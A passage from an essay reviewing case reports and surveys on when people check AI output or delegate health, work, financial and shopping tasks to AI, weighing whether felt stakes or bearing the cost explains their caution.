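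People who act on a chatbot's information can suffer serious harm. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced the salt with sodium bromide bought online. Three months later he came to a hospital with bromide poisoning, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he soon began to hallucinate.

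His doctors never saw the conversation, so they could not tell what ChatGPT had written or whether he had mentioned eating the substance. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. He could have searched for "sodium bromide toxicity" in a minute, and he surely would have if he had known the true stakes. The case therefore fits the felt-stakes claim. Because he suffered almost all the harm from the mistake himself, it also counts against the idea that bearing the loss is enough to make someone check.

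Other people use a chatbot because the alternative costs too much. Suppose seeing a doctor would lower someone's chance of a $10,000 harm from 2% to 1%, a saving of $100 on average. A patient with good insurance who pays $20 for the visit would come out ahead by going, but an uninsured patient who pays $150 would lose money. If the nearest appointment is six weeks away, the visit may also come too late to help. Like litigants who can't afford a lawyer, such patients may rely on an AI because they have no better option. A survey that counted everyone who skipped the doctor would group them with people who were merely overconfident.

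### Work that doesn't seem to matter

People may be less careful with routine work, where each mistake seems minor. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used AI in office and professional work at least once a week. Participants described 936 occasions when they had used it and reported, for each, whether they had thought critically, how much effort that took, and how confident they were in themselves and in the AI.

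Participants who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own abilities reported more. Some said they hadn't examined the output because the task was trivial or they were short of time. Others had wanted to improve the answer but didn't know enough about the subject. A common reason for reviewing the output carefully was to avoid bad consequences.

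This fits the felt-stakes claim, but it depends on people's memory and self-knowledge. A person who trusts an AI completely may not remember a time she should have checked, because nothing seemed wrong. Someone who spots an error at a glance may report little effort, even though the check worked. Nobody examined the finished work, so we can't tell whether the unreviewed answers were wrong more often than the reviewed ones. Skipping review of a trivial task is usually sensible, and becomes over-delegation only if people misjudge which tasks are trivial, as the bromide patient presumably did when he thought he was making a small change to his diet.

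Employers or clients also suffer much of the harm from mistakes at work. Lee and colleagues did not compare tasks by who would be harmed by an error, so participants who called a task unimportant may have meant unimportant to them personally.

### Who people expect to pay for a mistake

People who delegate to AI may not expect to bear a loss in full, even when they do. The FCA asked people what they could do if they used a chatbot such as ChatGPT for investment advice and something went wrong. Only 40% knew that they would have no formal way to complain. Another 21% wrongly thought that they could go to the official ombudsman for financial disputes, that the firm would have to consider their complaint, or both. The rest didn't know. Among people who already used AI for their personal finances, 41% chose a wrong answer.

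The people taking the risk are therefore the most likely to think they have some protection. Some of them may still expect to lose money, since a right to complain doesn't guarantee a refund. But the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a more direct misunderstanding. In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About a third (32%) wrongly thought that one of two official schemes would compensate them if AI advice went wrong.

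In the same survey, 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on an AI's output, although 86% understood that they needed to check its sources. So at least 24% held both views. They may have meant that the output is enough once its sources check out, or they may know they should check the sources but not intend to.

These mistaken beliefs make it harder to interpret behaviour. A researcher who recorded only who really bears the loss would put these investors in the self-paying group. If they were careless, that would look like evidence against the cost-bearer claim, even though some were careless because they expected someone else to pay.

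Most people likely to use shopping agents think someone else should pay when an agent makes an unwanted purchase. When YouGov asked them who was most responsible for putting such a purchase right, 33% chose the company offering the service, 22% the AI's developer, and only 28% the user. Forrester's *Consumers Aren't Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* also reports that consumers expect the AI platform to answer for mistakes, but aren't confident that anyone currently protects them. That doubt gives them a reason to be careful, and a clear guarantee would weaken that reason.

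A guarantee might not change most people's willingness to delegate, though. Retail Dive reports that in a survey by the advertising company RTB House, 42% of American millennials said they would let an agent buy things within a $250 budget if they could return them within seven days. About a third would without that option.

### Where caution gives way

People's reported behavior with payments is roughly as cautious as their stated views. Wilson reports that Ipsos asked 7,954 people in 15 countries who knew of AI tools whether they had used them for various kinds of shopping. Only 9% had let an AI buy things automatically, 24% would consider it and 52% would not. In the FCA's survey, 14% of those who used AI for personal finance tasks gave it ongoing access to their data, accounts or software. That is about 2% of everyone surveyed, far below the 13% who said they were willing to give an AI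 real-time access to their banking data.

Self-interest may not be the only reason these numbers are low. Agents that can pay for things are new, and many banks and shops don't yet support them. 21% of respondents in China and 24% in India had already let an AI buy things automatically, compared with 2% to 4% in Japan, France, Germany, Canada and the UK. Shoppers in all these countries bear the cost of a bad purchase, so bearing the cost can't explain a difference this large.

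The findings on financial advice are less reassuring. Among people who had used AI to choose a financial product, the share who told the FCA they had compared its advice with other sources ranged from 62% for credit cards to 80% for home insurance. For investments, where a mistake can cost thousands, it was 78%, so these users were no more likely to check than those choosing home insurance, and about one in five did not report making a comparison. The share who made no real comparison may well be higher, because people like to seem careful and a glance at one website would count.

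Trust in an AI system seems to be the most common reason people set aside their caution about using it. The FCA divided regular AI users into those who trusted AI to admit when it doesn't know something or to avoid misleading them, and those who did not. Although both groups would be risking their own money, 51% of the trusting group were likely to use an AI that managed their money by itself, compared with 21% of the others. The trusting group was also more likely to believe they could complain if AI advice went wrong (39% against 18%).

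Needing help can also make people more willing to delegate despite the risk. Among people the FCA classed as financially vulnerable, 28% would use the version that acts by itself, compared with 20% overall, although a large mistake could harm them more than most people. But only 14% of people in households earning under £15,000 would use it, so low income alone doesn't make people willing to delegate. Vulnerable people may hope that an AI will help them avoid missed payments, and it might do that better than they can.

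Convenience is the hardest of these influences to measure in a survey, because most respondents have never had an agent that saves them an hour a week. People who have used AI are more willing to delegate. In Wheeler and colleagues' study, people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task. In the FCA's survey, 28% of AI users would let it manage their money by itself. This could be because experience makes people less cautious or because less cautious people try AI first. Finding out which would require following the same people from before their first agent until long after the novelty wears off.
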